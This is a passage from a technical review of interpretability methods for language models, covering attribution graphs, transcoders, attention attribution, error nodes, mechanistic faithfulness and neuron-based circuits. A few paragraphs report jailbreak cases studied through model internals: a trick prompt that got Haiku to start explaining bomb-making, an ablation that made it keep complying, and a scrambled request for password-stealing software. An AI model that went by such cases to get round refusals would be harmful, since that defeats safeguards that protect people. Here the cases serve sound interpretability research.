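The standard method scales poorly to long conversations because the number of nodes grows with the number of tokens. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) therefore trained SAEs on activations averaged over each conversation turn. They estimate that, with features from four layers, a 10-turn conversation of 250 tokens would need about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000.

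They applied this to a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refused requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. Pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300. They traced the nonsense by hand to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. A graph made from ordinary SAE features led instead to features for "chemical compound names" and "JSON". This single example doesn't show how often the approach works.

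Mazur and colleagues extended the local replacement model to image generators. As noise removal progressed in the FLUX models they tested, attribution moved from the part of the network that processes text to the part that processes the image. They also used the graphs to choose which features to edit when correcting a colour prior, a model's tendency to give an object a default colour. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, editing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often and destroyed the object less often than editing features chosen because they were active together, but it still destroyed a third of the objects.

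## What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs can miss anything that acts by changing where a model attends, as the word "National" probably does in the "DAG" graph. They also leave out features that mattered because they were inactive, and can't trace anything back through the part of a computation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

### Frozen attention

A standard graph fixes attention at its recorded values, so it shows what information moved but not why it moved from a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

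One of these prompts is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". In this behaviour, called induction, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeats what came after it. The graph has strong edges directly from "Sally" in the prompt to the answer, so it shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied from that token instead of from "visiting". Earlier researchers had explained this step in two-layer models, where an attention head attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word.

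The gap is more serious when nobody knows the mechanism in advance. Haiku answers B when asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the options. It would presumably look much the same for any question whose answer was B, because the model chose between the options through attention, which the graph does not explain.

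Tests of a graph can miss the same effects, because they usually hold attention fixed too. In one experiment, a trick prompt led Haiku to start explaining how to make a bomb, but after one sentence it wrote "However" and refused to continue. The researchers then set its features for the start of a new sentence to zero. With attention fixed, Haiku mostly still refused, but without the "However". When attention could change, it continued to comply. The features seem to have enabled the refusal by changing where the model attended, which neither the graph nor the fixed-attention test could reveal.

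### Attributing attention to pairs of features

A head's attention to a token depends on a score. The head multiplies the residual stream at the current position by one matrix to get a query, and the stream at the other token by a second matrix to get a key. The score is the dot product of the two. If we combine the matrices into a single matrix W_QK and ignore scaling, the score is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

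where x_q and x_k are the streams at the query and key positions. Each stream is approximately a sum of features, so we can multiply out the product:

score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and fᵢ are the strength and direction of a feature on the query side, and bⱼ and gⱼ are those of a feature on the key side. Suppose an "Aunt" feature has a strength of 2 at the second "Aunt", a "name of an aunt" feature has a strength of 2 at "Sally", and the weight between them is 0.5. Together they add 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2 to the score. If either feature were absent, the other would add nothing through this pair, so any division of the 2 between them would be arbitrary.

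Ge and colleagues split scores in this way in 2024. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added the method to Anthropic's attribution graphs, which also required finding out which heads each edge runs through. If two features are separated by five layers of 12 heads, and information can pass through one head or none at each layer, there are 13⁵, or about 371,000, possible routes, even before counting stops at other tokens. The team therefore trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and each head's share of it can be calculated. But this makes edges through MLP blocks nonlinear, which is the problem transcoders were used to avoid.

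On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this method finds both parts of the mechanism. At the first "Sally", a "first name" feature on the query side interacts with a feature for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. The heads involved copy the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a small set of heads attends to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

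Kamath and colleagues tested the second half by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side of 3–10% of the model's heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They think they had to change so many heads because other heads compensate. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. The explanation doesn't cover word order, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts.

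In the multiple-choice example, the heads responsible for the answer attend to tokens where "correct answer" features are active, and attend more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. The team suppressed these features on option B and added them to A or C, and reported that the results confirmed the mechanism. How the model identifies 1945 as correct is still only partly known. The "correct answer" features receive input from features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the phrase "end of World War II", but error nodes obscure the rest of the computation.

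The method also revealed how Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers had guessed that the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. In both cases, the answer depends on fairly generic features at the word "banana", but different heads carry the information. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, others when it doesn't, and each group turns the information into a different answer. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads help to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. A graph that adds all the heads together would not show this difference between heads.

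A token's score still doesn't fully explain how much attention it gets, because that also depends on the other tokens' scores. The model raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If "Sally" has a score of 2 and two other tokens have scores of 0, "Sally" gets 79% of the attention. If one of the others also scored 2, that share would fall to 47%, even though the score for "Sally" would be the same. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the pairs that lower the other tokens' scores, but they have to look for the important ones by hand.

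### Dictionaries for attention layers

The number of pairs is itself a problem, since 100 active features at each of two positions give 10,000 pairs to consider for a single head. Looking at one head at a time can also mislead if a behaviour is spread over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. *Progress on Attention*, an informal update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports evidence for this from a dictionary whose features each move information through a weighted combination of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error.

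That dictionary uses the original model's attention patterns, so it can't explain them. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to train a wide attention layer that would replace the original and compute its own patterns. The new layer produced some interpretable heads, but the researchers couldn't get it to train well.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with a similar design called Lorsa. It replaces the 12 attention heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 heads that can each write in only one direction, and 64 of them are active per token. About a quarter of the learned heads correspond to behaviour spread over several of the original heads. Automatic labels described Lorsa heads better than SAE features in 6 of 24 layer-by-layer comparisons and worse in 3, with the other 15 tied.

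Lorsa heads can be very specific. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three of them pass along the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Lorsa is less successful at separating the reasons heads attend where they do. Performance fell when the researchers simplified the query and key calculations, so groups of 64 heads in Pythia share the same query and key weights, and it isn't certain that each head can be understood on its own.

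*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines Lorsa with transcoders to describe both the attention layers and the MLP blocks of Leela Chess Zero. The researchers calculate each edge by removing a feature, rerunning the network and measuring how much a later feature changes. Attention isn't frozen during the rerun, so the edges can include effects on where the network attends, but they don't identify the pair of features responsible. In one position, the network assigned a probability of 28.8% to a move that delivered checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture. The researchers traced this to features that seem to overstate a pawn's defensive importance.

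*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool with graphs of the language model Qwen3-1.7B that include both Lorsa nodes and transcoder features. For each Lorsa node, the tool also lists the query and key features that contribute most to its attention.

Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Across ten attribution graphs, explaining 90% of the attribution required 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. However, the explanations describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

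Frozen attention is still the usual approach. Barez and colleagues described it as part of circuit tracing in November 2026, and Mazur and colleagues used it for image generators that year. A larger transcoder dictionary wouldn't explain the attention patterns, because a transcoder reads and writes at a single token position and the graph would still take those patterns from the original model. Once researchers attribute attention scores to pairs of features, a better dictionary could shrink the error terms. But if it also doubled the number of active features at both positions, researchers would have four times as many pairs to examine.

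### Features that matter because they are off

An inactive feature has no outgoing edges, so it doesn't appear in the graph. Leaving out inactive features makes graphs small enough to read, but it assumes that only active features explain the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues give a counterexample from their team's work on Haiku. The model has "can't answer" features, which promote replies such as apologizing for not knowing. These features seem to be on by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for familiar names and known answers switch them off. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from features for the dialogue format and −4 from a feature for a familiar name. Its total input is −1, so it stays off. A graph of the model's answer would then omit this feature and fail to show why the model answered instead of declining.

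The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing two prompts. One asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, and Haiku answers "Basketball". The other asks the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name, and Haiku apologises that it can't find any record of him. The "can't answer" features are active on the Batkin prompt but weak or inactive on the Jordan prompt. The researchers then added these features to the Jordan graph by hand. Inactive features can still have incoming edges, and here the edges showed that features for known names and known answers were suppressing the "can't answer" features.

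Interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical". But the account is probably incomplete, because activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse to answer about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

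The same circuit may explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named one the researcher hadn't written. Some of the features for known names and answers were weakly active. When the team strongly suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer. The model had apparently learned to recognise the name without learning which papers the researcher had written.

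Comparing prompts works only if researchers already have some idea of what might be missing. A different pair would reveal different features, and a feature that is off on both prompts stays hidden. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed. In the example above, removing the familiar-name feature would raise the input from −1 to +3, so the search would find the suppressed feature. If two features each contributed −4, the input would be −5, and removing either would only raise it to −1, so the search would miss the suppressed feature even though it was suppressed more strongly.

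A larger dictionary could help by including a suppressed feature that a smaller one lacks, but the graph would still leave that feature out. The larger dictionary would also make suppressed features harder to find, because any inactive feature is a candidate, and nearly all the features in Haiku's largest dictionary are already inactive on any given token.

### What error nodes contain

Error nodes have no inputs, so any path traced back to one ends there. On unusual text, there can be so many error nodes that the whole graph is useless. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled letters and random capitals. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what had activated those features. They note that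 the transcoder would be expected to do better on more typical text.

The errors seem to contain information that the model uses, rather than just random noise. Marks and colleagues found the first sign of this when removing the residual stream's errors made their sparse feature circuits perform much worse. A small follow-up on Gemma-2-2B found the same for sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to match "girls". The most influential errors were concentrated at "that" and "hate". Their estimated influence agreed almost perfectly with the effect of patching them, so their importance doesn't seem to be an artefact of the gradient method.

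Unlike attribution graphs, sparse feature circuits give error nodes incoming edges, which makes it possible to investigate where an error comes from. In the Gemma circuit, a series of errors leads to a "plural subject" feature in layer 18. The researchers suggest that the model builds this feature over several layers, and that the SAEs detect it only once it is complete. The errors would then be its unfinished stages. This is speculative, and the researchers don't fully agree on it.

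Different methods also seem to share some of their errors. He and colleagues compared Lorsa with SAEs trained on the same attention layers. The two tended to have larger errors in the same layers and on the same tokens, and their errors pointed in related directions. Since the two methods work differently, this suggests that both miss some of the same structure.

A larger dictionary helps more with error than with attention or inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the error to dictionaries that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents, and their graphs improved as the dictionaries grew, though with diminishing returns. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the graphs more than enlarging the dictionaries did. If some errors are unfinished features, adding more features at a single layer may do little to remove them,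 and dictionaries that span several layers are more promising. For scrambled requests, training the dictionary on similar text might help more.

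## Whether the replacement computes as the model does

An attribution graph with no error nodes could still misdescribe the model, because its edges connect transcoder features, and a transcoder can produce the same output as an MLP block by different steps. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement uses the same steps as the original network.

### Why matching activations is not enough

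The argument for treating a graph as a description of the model runs as follows:

1. The replacement's activations match the model's.
2. The graph describes how the replacement produces its activations.
3. The graph therefore describes how the model produces them.

In the local replacement model, the first two statements are true by construction, because the error terms make up for any mismatch. The third doesn't follow from them, since two procedures can reach the same result in different ways. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives sorting algorithms as an example.

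The problem is less serious for SAEs, because a description of what a layer's activations contain can be accurate however the model computed them.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that Haiku's Dallas graph explains a substitute for Haiku, so it explains Haiku itself only if the substitute computes the same way. Comparing outputs can't establish this, because two different mechanisms may agree on every test. Interventions are a partly independent check, because researchers alter the transcoder's features but observe the original model's answer. A wrong account of the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

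Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training text could have learned a different function from the model's, which would then produce large errors on unusual inputs. They hope to reduce this risk by training on varied text and by matching the model's activations at every layer instead of only its final output. Olah agrees that matching every layer limits how far the CLT and the model can diverge, because each transcoder has only one nonlinear step to reach the right result.

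Faithfulness is also different from simplicity. If a transcoder accurately breaks a model's number helix into hundreds of separate features, the description is longer than necessary, which Olah calls "more of a tax" on understanding, but it isn't misleading. A simple description can be unfaithful, as the examples below show.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) treat good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. They split the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the originals, rather than training a substitute, and count some pieces as important on each input. Under their stricter test, the decomposition is faithful if removing any combination of the other pieces, partly or completely, leaves the output unchanged.

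Suppose one piece raises the answer's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so their effects could go undetected in a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once. Removing either one alone changes the score by 3, so both count as important under the stricter test. Bushnaq's team also requires each piece to be simple, because an undivided network would pass the test as a single piece.

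In a four-layer language model, an average of 205 of roughly 10,000 pieces were important at each token position. The result only partly met the standard, because a 20-step search for the most damaging removals produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the model's predictions, but a 160-step search produced 25.3. When each method was trained in its usual way, the pieces preserved predictions better than transcoders did for a given number of active units. That advantage disappeared when the training objectives were matched, although the transcoders did less well when the test differed from their training.

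### A transcoder that memorises an input

Olah built a network that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two ReLU neurons per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each output depends only on its own input. When a transcoder trained on random inputs, it recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature with the strength

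ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

where λ and b are constants. This feature responds to p and adds p to the output. The original network has no such unit and treats p like any other input. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three inputs also changed, so that they stay off when the input is p.

The sparsity penalty favours memorising. It takes three active ordinary features to handle p but only one memorising feature, and the tanh penalty on that one can be less than half the penalty on the three. How much the transcoder memorised depended on the strength of the penalty multiplied by the frequency of the repeated input.

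The transcoder gives the right output at p but can give wrong outputs for nearby inputs. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the memorising feature has a strength of 1 at p and correctly outputs (1, 1, 1) for the first three values. If x₂ falls to 0.9, the original network outputs (1, 0.9, 1). The feature's strength falls to 0.9, so on its own it outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An attribution graph for p would therefore show x₂ contributing to y₁ and y₃, although in the original network it affects only y₂.

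Olah describes the work as very preliminary, but the conditions are not unusual, since licences and other standard passages recur in ordinary training text. A language model may itself have memorised such a passage, in which case a feature that memorises it would be faithful to the model. However, the feature looks the same whether or not the model has memorised the passage.

### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

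*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, describes another way for a replacement to go wrong. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, so they knew every step of its computation. The network determines whether (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) is true. Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP block computes

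e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second block computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The sum e + f + g + h therefore counts how many of the two XORs are true, and i is 1 only when the count is 2.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both blocks perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second layer. Eight first-layer features did all the work, including one for each of the four inputs that make the whole expression true. One way to build such a feature is

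ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

This feature equals 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other fifteen inputs. Its first decoder can write e and g, and its second can write i. A graph of this replacement has a path from the inputs through the feature to i, but no edge from e, f, g or h to i. In the original network, i depends entirely on those four values. If researchers erase them before the second block reads them, i is always 0.

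Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) can't take this shortcut, because a first-layer feature can't write to the second block's output. In PLTs trained on the same network, the second layer's features read e, f, g and h and were active only when the whole expression was true.

The CLT's sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because an extra decoder adds much less to the penalty than an extra feature does. With the penalty's constants at 1, a feature of strength 1 with one decoder of length 1 has a penalty of 0.76. A second decoder of the same length raises the joint length to 1.41 and the penalty to 0.89, an increase of 0.13. Activating a separate feature in the second layer would add another 0.76. Both solutions give the right outputs, so the reconstruction loss doesn't offset this difference.

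The same saving allows a CLT to merge a chain of Copenhagen features into one. Merging does little harm if successive layers only strengthen the same feature, but it hides a step if a later layer turns the earlier result into something new, as the second block does when it combines two XORs. The Copenhagen chain may involve some of both. In the PLT graph, Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the two kinds strengthened each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange. If it also happens in the original model, they say, the CLT is unfaithful there.

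The researchers behind the XOR example suggest letting features write only to the next few layers, or penalising the sum of the decoders' lengths instead of their joint length. In a discussion of the work, someone who had tried the second idea on CLTs for the language model Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread across layers. This may be because a second decoder would still add little to the penalty. In the example above, the summed length would be 2 and the penalty 0.96, of which the second decoder would add only 0.20.

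### Signs of skipped steps in language models

If CLTs tend to skip steps, their early layers should contain a disproportionate share of the active features. When CLTs and PLTs were trained on GPT-2 Small with 10,000 features per layer, the CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, whereas the PLTs had similar numbers in every layer.

They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, using public dictionaries. With the CLT, nearly all the positive contributions to the model's top prediction came from features in the first two layers, whereas with the PLTs, contributions built up steadily across the model's full depth. Different groups trained these dictionaries, so training differences could explain part of the gap.

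Neither pattern proves that the CLTs are unfaithful, because they are designed to merge repeated features, and harmless merging would also move activity to earlier layers. A more informative case comes from the MIT software licence, where Gemma completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell".

The PLT graph contains a group of features for forms of "sell" and another for lists of present-tense verbs, which together produce the answer. The verb features were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, so they aren't specific to the licence. When the researchers reversed these features at 0.7 times their strength, Gemma wrote "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up.

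The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features. Its features for "sell" receive most of their input directly from the first two layers, so Gemma appears to have simply memorised the passage. According to the PLT graph, Gemma relies heavily on general knowledge of grammar and partly on memorisation. The two graphs lead to different predictions about how Gemma would handle a reworded licence.

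*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examines public CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature relied on its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in the model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The paper interprets this as a preliminary hint that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. This evidence is weak, because a feature that several layers compute together might not resemble any one neuron even if the CLT described it correctly.

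### Whether a shortcut matters if it predicts well

One reader of the XOR work objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads researchers to mispredict behaviour on new inputs. On this view, a shallow circuit that always predicts the right behaviour is good enough. Lange, one of the researchers, replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two models could both multiply perfectly, and so agree on every new problem, even if one used repeated addition and the other used the method taught in school.

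For the XOR network, we can build four features like the one above, varying the signs of (a − b) and (c − d) to cover the four true inputs. Their sum equals the original network's i for every input between −1 and 1, including fractions that neither was built for, so no test on these inputs could distinguish the two. Erasing e, f, g and h would distinguish them, because it sets the original network's i to 0 while the shortcut's graph predicts no change.

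The reader's standard is therefore reasonable for someone who only wants to predict a model's answers. It is too weak for attribution graphs, because researchers also use them to decide where to intervene and to check whether a model carries out an intermediate step. The two sides would disagree much less if the standard included predictions about interventions.

Another reader suggested that a CLT can be faithful with features in only one layer, since a single MLP block could compute the whole XOR expression. Lange answered that this network uses two steps, and that a CLT is supposed to reveal how the network solved the task. A CLT with perfect reconstruction can still fail to reveal this.

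The evidence from language models is harder to defend. The same reader thought the licence example might show only that one CLT had failed to learn one feature. The researchers replied that the sparsity penalty makes such omissions likely, but a single example can't establish how common they are. They also acknowledged that nobody knows Gemma's true circuit for the licence, so the CLT could be right and the intermediate step could be an artifact of the PLTs. Intervening on the verb features changed Gemma's own output, which makes an artifact less likely but doesn't prove that Gemma normally relies on those features as much as the PLT graph implies.

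### Comparing responses to the same change

Without a known circuit to compare against, researchers can test whether changes to a model have the effects that the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues did this for individual examples and for whole graphs. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how much downstream features changed, relative to their original strength. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large influence but no ablation effect, or the reverse.

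A graph's influence scores are thus a good guide to which features affect which others. But influence ignores signs, so the test didn't check whether the graph has the right sign for each effect. The researchers also held attention fixed, which makes the effects on direct targets agree with the graph almost automatically.

A second test compared the local replacement model with the original more directly. The researchers made the same change in both models, such as altering a feature in an early layer, and measured each model's response as its activations with the change minus its activations without it. One layer after the change, the two response vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

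The discrepancies grew over further layers. The direction of the response became gradually less accurate, while errors in its size could become catastrophic, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that the local replacement model's fixed normalisation causes the errors in size. In the original model, normalisation would adjust to the change and limit its growth.

A larger dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee a more faithful replacement, even though it generally reconstructs activations better. Directional accuracy also got slightly worse as dictionaries grew. CLTs and PLTs differed less than the XOR example might suggest, and their cosine similarities were broadly alike. PLTs had a lower squared error one layer after the change, but their errors then built up slightly faster, possibly because signals pass through more features.

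The interventions on acronyms and addition could succeed despite these results because they were much less demanding tests of the graph. The researchers usually altered several features together, chose the layers where the effect was largest, and checked mainly whether other groups of features became stronger or weaker. A graph can pass such tests and still be unable to predict how much one feature affects another many layers later.

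### Matching the Jacobian

Training could also reward faithfulness directly. Olah proposes comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's, as well as their outputs. In the absolute-value network, the Jacobian at p has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere for the first three inputs and outputs, because each output depends only on its own input. With the memorising feature alone, λ = 1 makes all nine entries 1. The proposed penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries:

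‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Here it equals 6, even though the two outputs at p are identical.

Calculating the full Jacobians would be extremely expensive for a large model. With 2,048 inputs and outputs, each would have more than four million entries. Olah instead multiplies both by a random vector v and compares the results:

‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

With backpropagation, this takes little compute, and the average result over many random vectors is proportional to the full penalty. In the example, v could be a list of three random signs. The result is 12 if all three signs are the same, which happens for two of the eight possible lists, and 4 for the other six. The average is 6, equal to the full penalty.

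Adding this penalty removed the memorising feature from Olah's transcoder, although the ordinary features for the three repeated inputs remained slightly distorted. Training can also reduce the penalty without making the transcoder compute as the MLP does. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so an ordinary sparsity penalty adds little for it, but it can have a large gradient. Such features can make the transcoder's Jacobian match the MLP's. The tanh penalty makes this harder because it penalises weak activity more heavily.

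A perfect match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's might not be desirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, activating it makes the MLP slightly sensitive to those things too. A transcoder that reproduced the whole Jacobian would have to copy these side effects of superposition. Olah therefore recommends a closer match but doesn't expect an exact one.

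The choice of Jacobians also matters. In the XOR network, the four-feature shortcut gives i the same gradients with respect to a, b, c and d as the original does, so researchers would not detect it by comparing Jacobians from input to output. They would detect it by comparing how the second block responds to its own input, because when the expression is true, the original i rises with e, f, g and h, but the CLT has no active second-layer feature that could respond to them.

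Olah tested the method only on the toy problem. Real transcoders have plenty of room for improvement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that the Jacobian of a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the Jacobian of the MLP, and that nearly all of this similarity came from features resembling single neurons.

### A language model with known features

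Toy networks have known mechanisms but don't process language, and the mechanisms of ordinary language models are unknown. To address both limitations, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active ones contribute to its output for any token. That output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of description that SAEs and transcoders are meant to recover.

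The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. One responds to the moral at the end of a story, another to loud noises. When a language model used descriptions of the neurons to predict whether a text would activate them, it was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

Korznikov's team trained an SAE and a transcoder to produce the output of the middle layer's MLP, and gave each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. For each neuron's output vector, they found the most similar feature direction in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also had a lower reconstruction error (0.010 compared with 0.038).

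This is surprising because the SAE has the easier task. It receives the output it has to reproduce, and it could have represented all the true vectors exactly. Korznikov and colleagues think that an SAE can reconstruct activations well from convenient but wrong directions, and that having to compute the MLP's output from its input rules out many of these.

The transcoder might have had an unfair advantage because it had the same form as the MLP, so the team repeated the comparison with other selection rules and with four or 16 active features instead of eight, using three seeds each time. The transcoder was better in every case. With four active features, for example, its similarity was 0.661, compared with 0.378 for the alternative.

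The test is good evidence that predicting a block's output from its input helps recover the block's own units, at least in a small model of this design. Recovery was far from complete, since a cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The measure can also overstate recovery, because the same learned feature can count as the best match for several neurons. The experiment covered one layer at a time, so it couldn't detect the skipped steps that make CLTs a concern.

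The advantage may not hold for all models and measures. Shi and colleagues note that the developers of Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries, found transcoders worse than SAEs trained on MLP outputs in all six Gemma 2 2B layers they compared. Gemma's true features are unknown, though, so that comparison couldn't measure how well either method recovers them.

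## Learned features compared with the network's own neurons

Most doubts about transcoders arise because a transcoder replaces part of the model. Researchers could avoid this by building attribution graphs from the model's own MLP neurons, which need no extra training and introduce no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues said in 2025 that their method could use neurons instead of transcoders and still give useful insights, but they chose transcoders because neurons are often polysemantic and did worse in their tests. Work from 2026 suggests that neurons perform better than those tests indicated, and that many of the most active transcoder features closely resemble neurons.

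### The comparison that favoured dictionaries

Ameisen and colleagues set neurons with activations below a threshold to zero, and tested a range of thresholds. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders both did substantially better than the remaining neurons on every measure, including reconstruction error and automatic interpretability scores. Raising the threshold left neurons that were easier to interpret, because strongly active neurons were more interpretable than weakly active ones. But it also discarded more of the block's output without compensating for the loss.

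The threshold also selected neurons by activation, which does not reliably indicate how much a neuron affects the answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object that the 2025 work never reported the simplest comparison, applying the same tracing method to all the neurons.

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, had already found a much smaller gap on a standard set of tests. One test measures how well a few units identify a property of a text, such as its sentiment. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, neurons scored 0.827, an SAE 0.846 and a transcoder 0.854. But neurons in a transformer with random weights scored 0.798, so similar scores on this test are weak evidence that the units are equally good.

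### Relevance-based attribution

Arora and colleagues made two changes that made neurons competitive with SAE features. The first was to use the activations inside the MLP block, whereas earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the block's output. This output, which has 4,096 coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B, goes into the residual stream. The residual stream has no special axes, so a single neuron usually affects many coordinates. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) adds 1 to each of four coordinates. A circuit can represent this contribution with one neuron but would need four output coordinates to do the same.

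When the team used integrated gradients to choose the nodes, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller, but they were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

The other change replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching, or RelP. Arora's team developed it at the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, who described it in *RelP* (2025). The method adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs. In RelP, a unit's score is the change in its activation between two prompts, multiplied by a coefficient from this backward pass. Ordinary attribution patching uses the gradient in its place.

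The coefficients come from a simplified copy of the network. As in attribution graphs, attention weights and normalisation factors stay fixed at their values on the prompt. The MLP neurons need an additional rule because most recent language models use gated MLP blocks, where each neuron takes two readings of its input, g and u, and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU(g) is g times a factor s, which is close to 1 when g is large and positive and close to 0 when g is large and negative. RelP holds s fixed and treats the activation as the product s × g × u. If s is 1, g is 4 and u is 3, the activation is 12. Activation times gradient credits 12 to each of the two readings, g and u, for a total of 24. RelP halves the gradient wherever two readings are multiplied, so each receives 6 and the total equals the activation. Without this rule, a path through three gated blocks would receive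 eight times its proper credit.

For this product, integrated gradients from zero would also give 6 to each reading, but RelP needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP's scores with those from activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model must name the person receiving an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for ordinary gradients. RelP did better across the eight models they tested, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

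The advantage is less clear for larger components. Arora and colleagues also tried RelP on a benchmark that scores whole attention heads and MLP blocks. RelP's average error on Llama 3.1 was 0.08, the same as for the best method based on ordinary gradients.

### Circuits made of neurons

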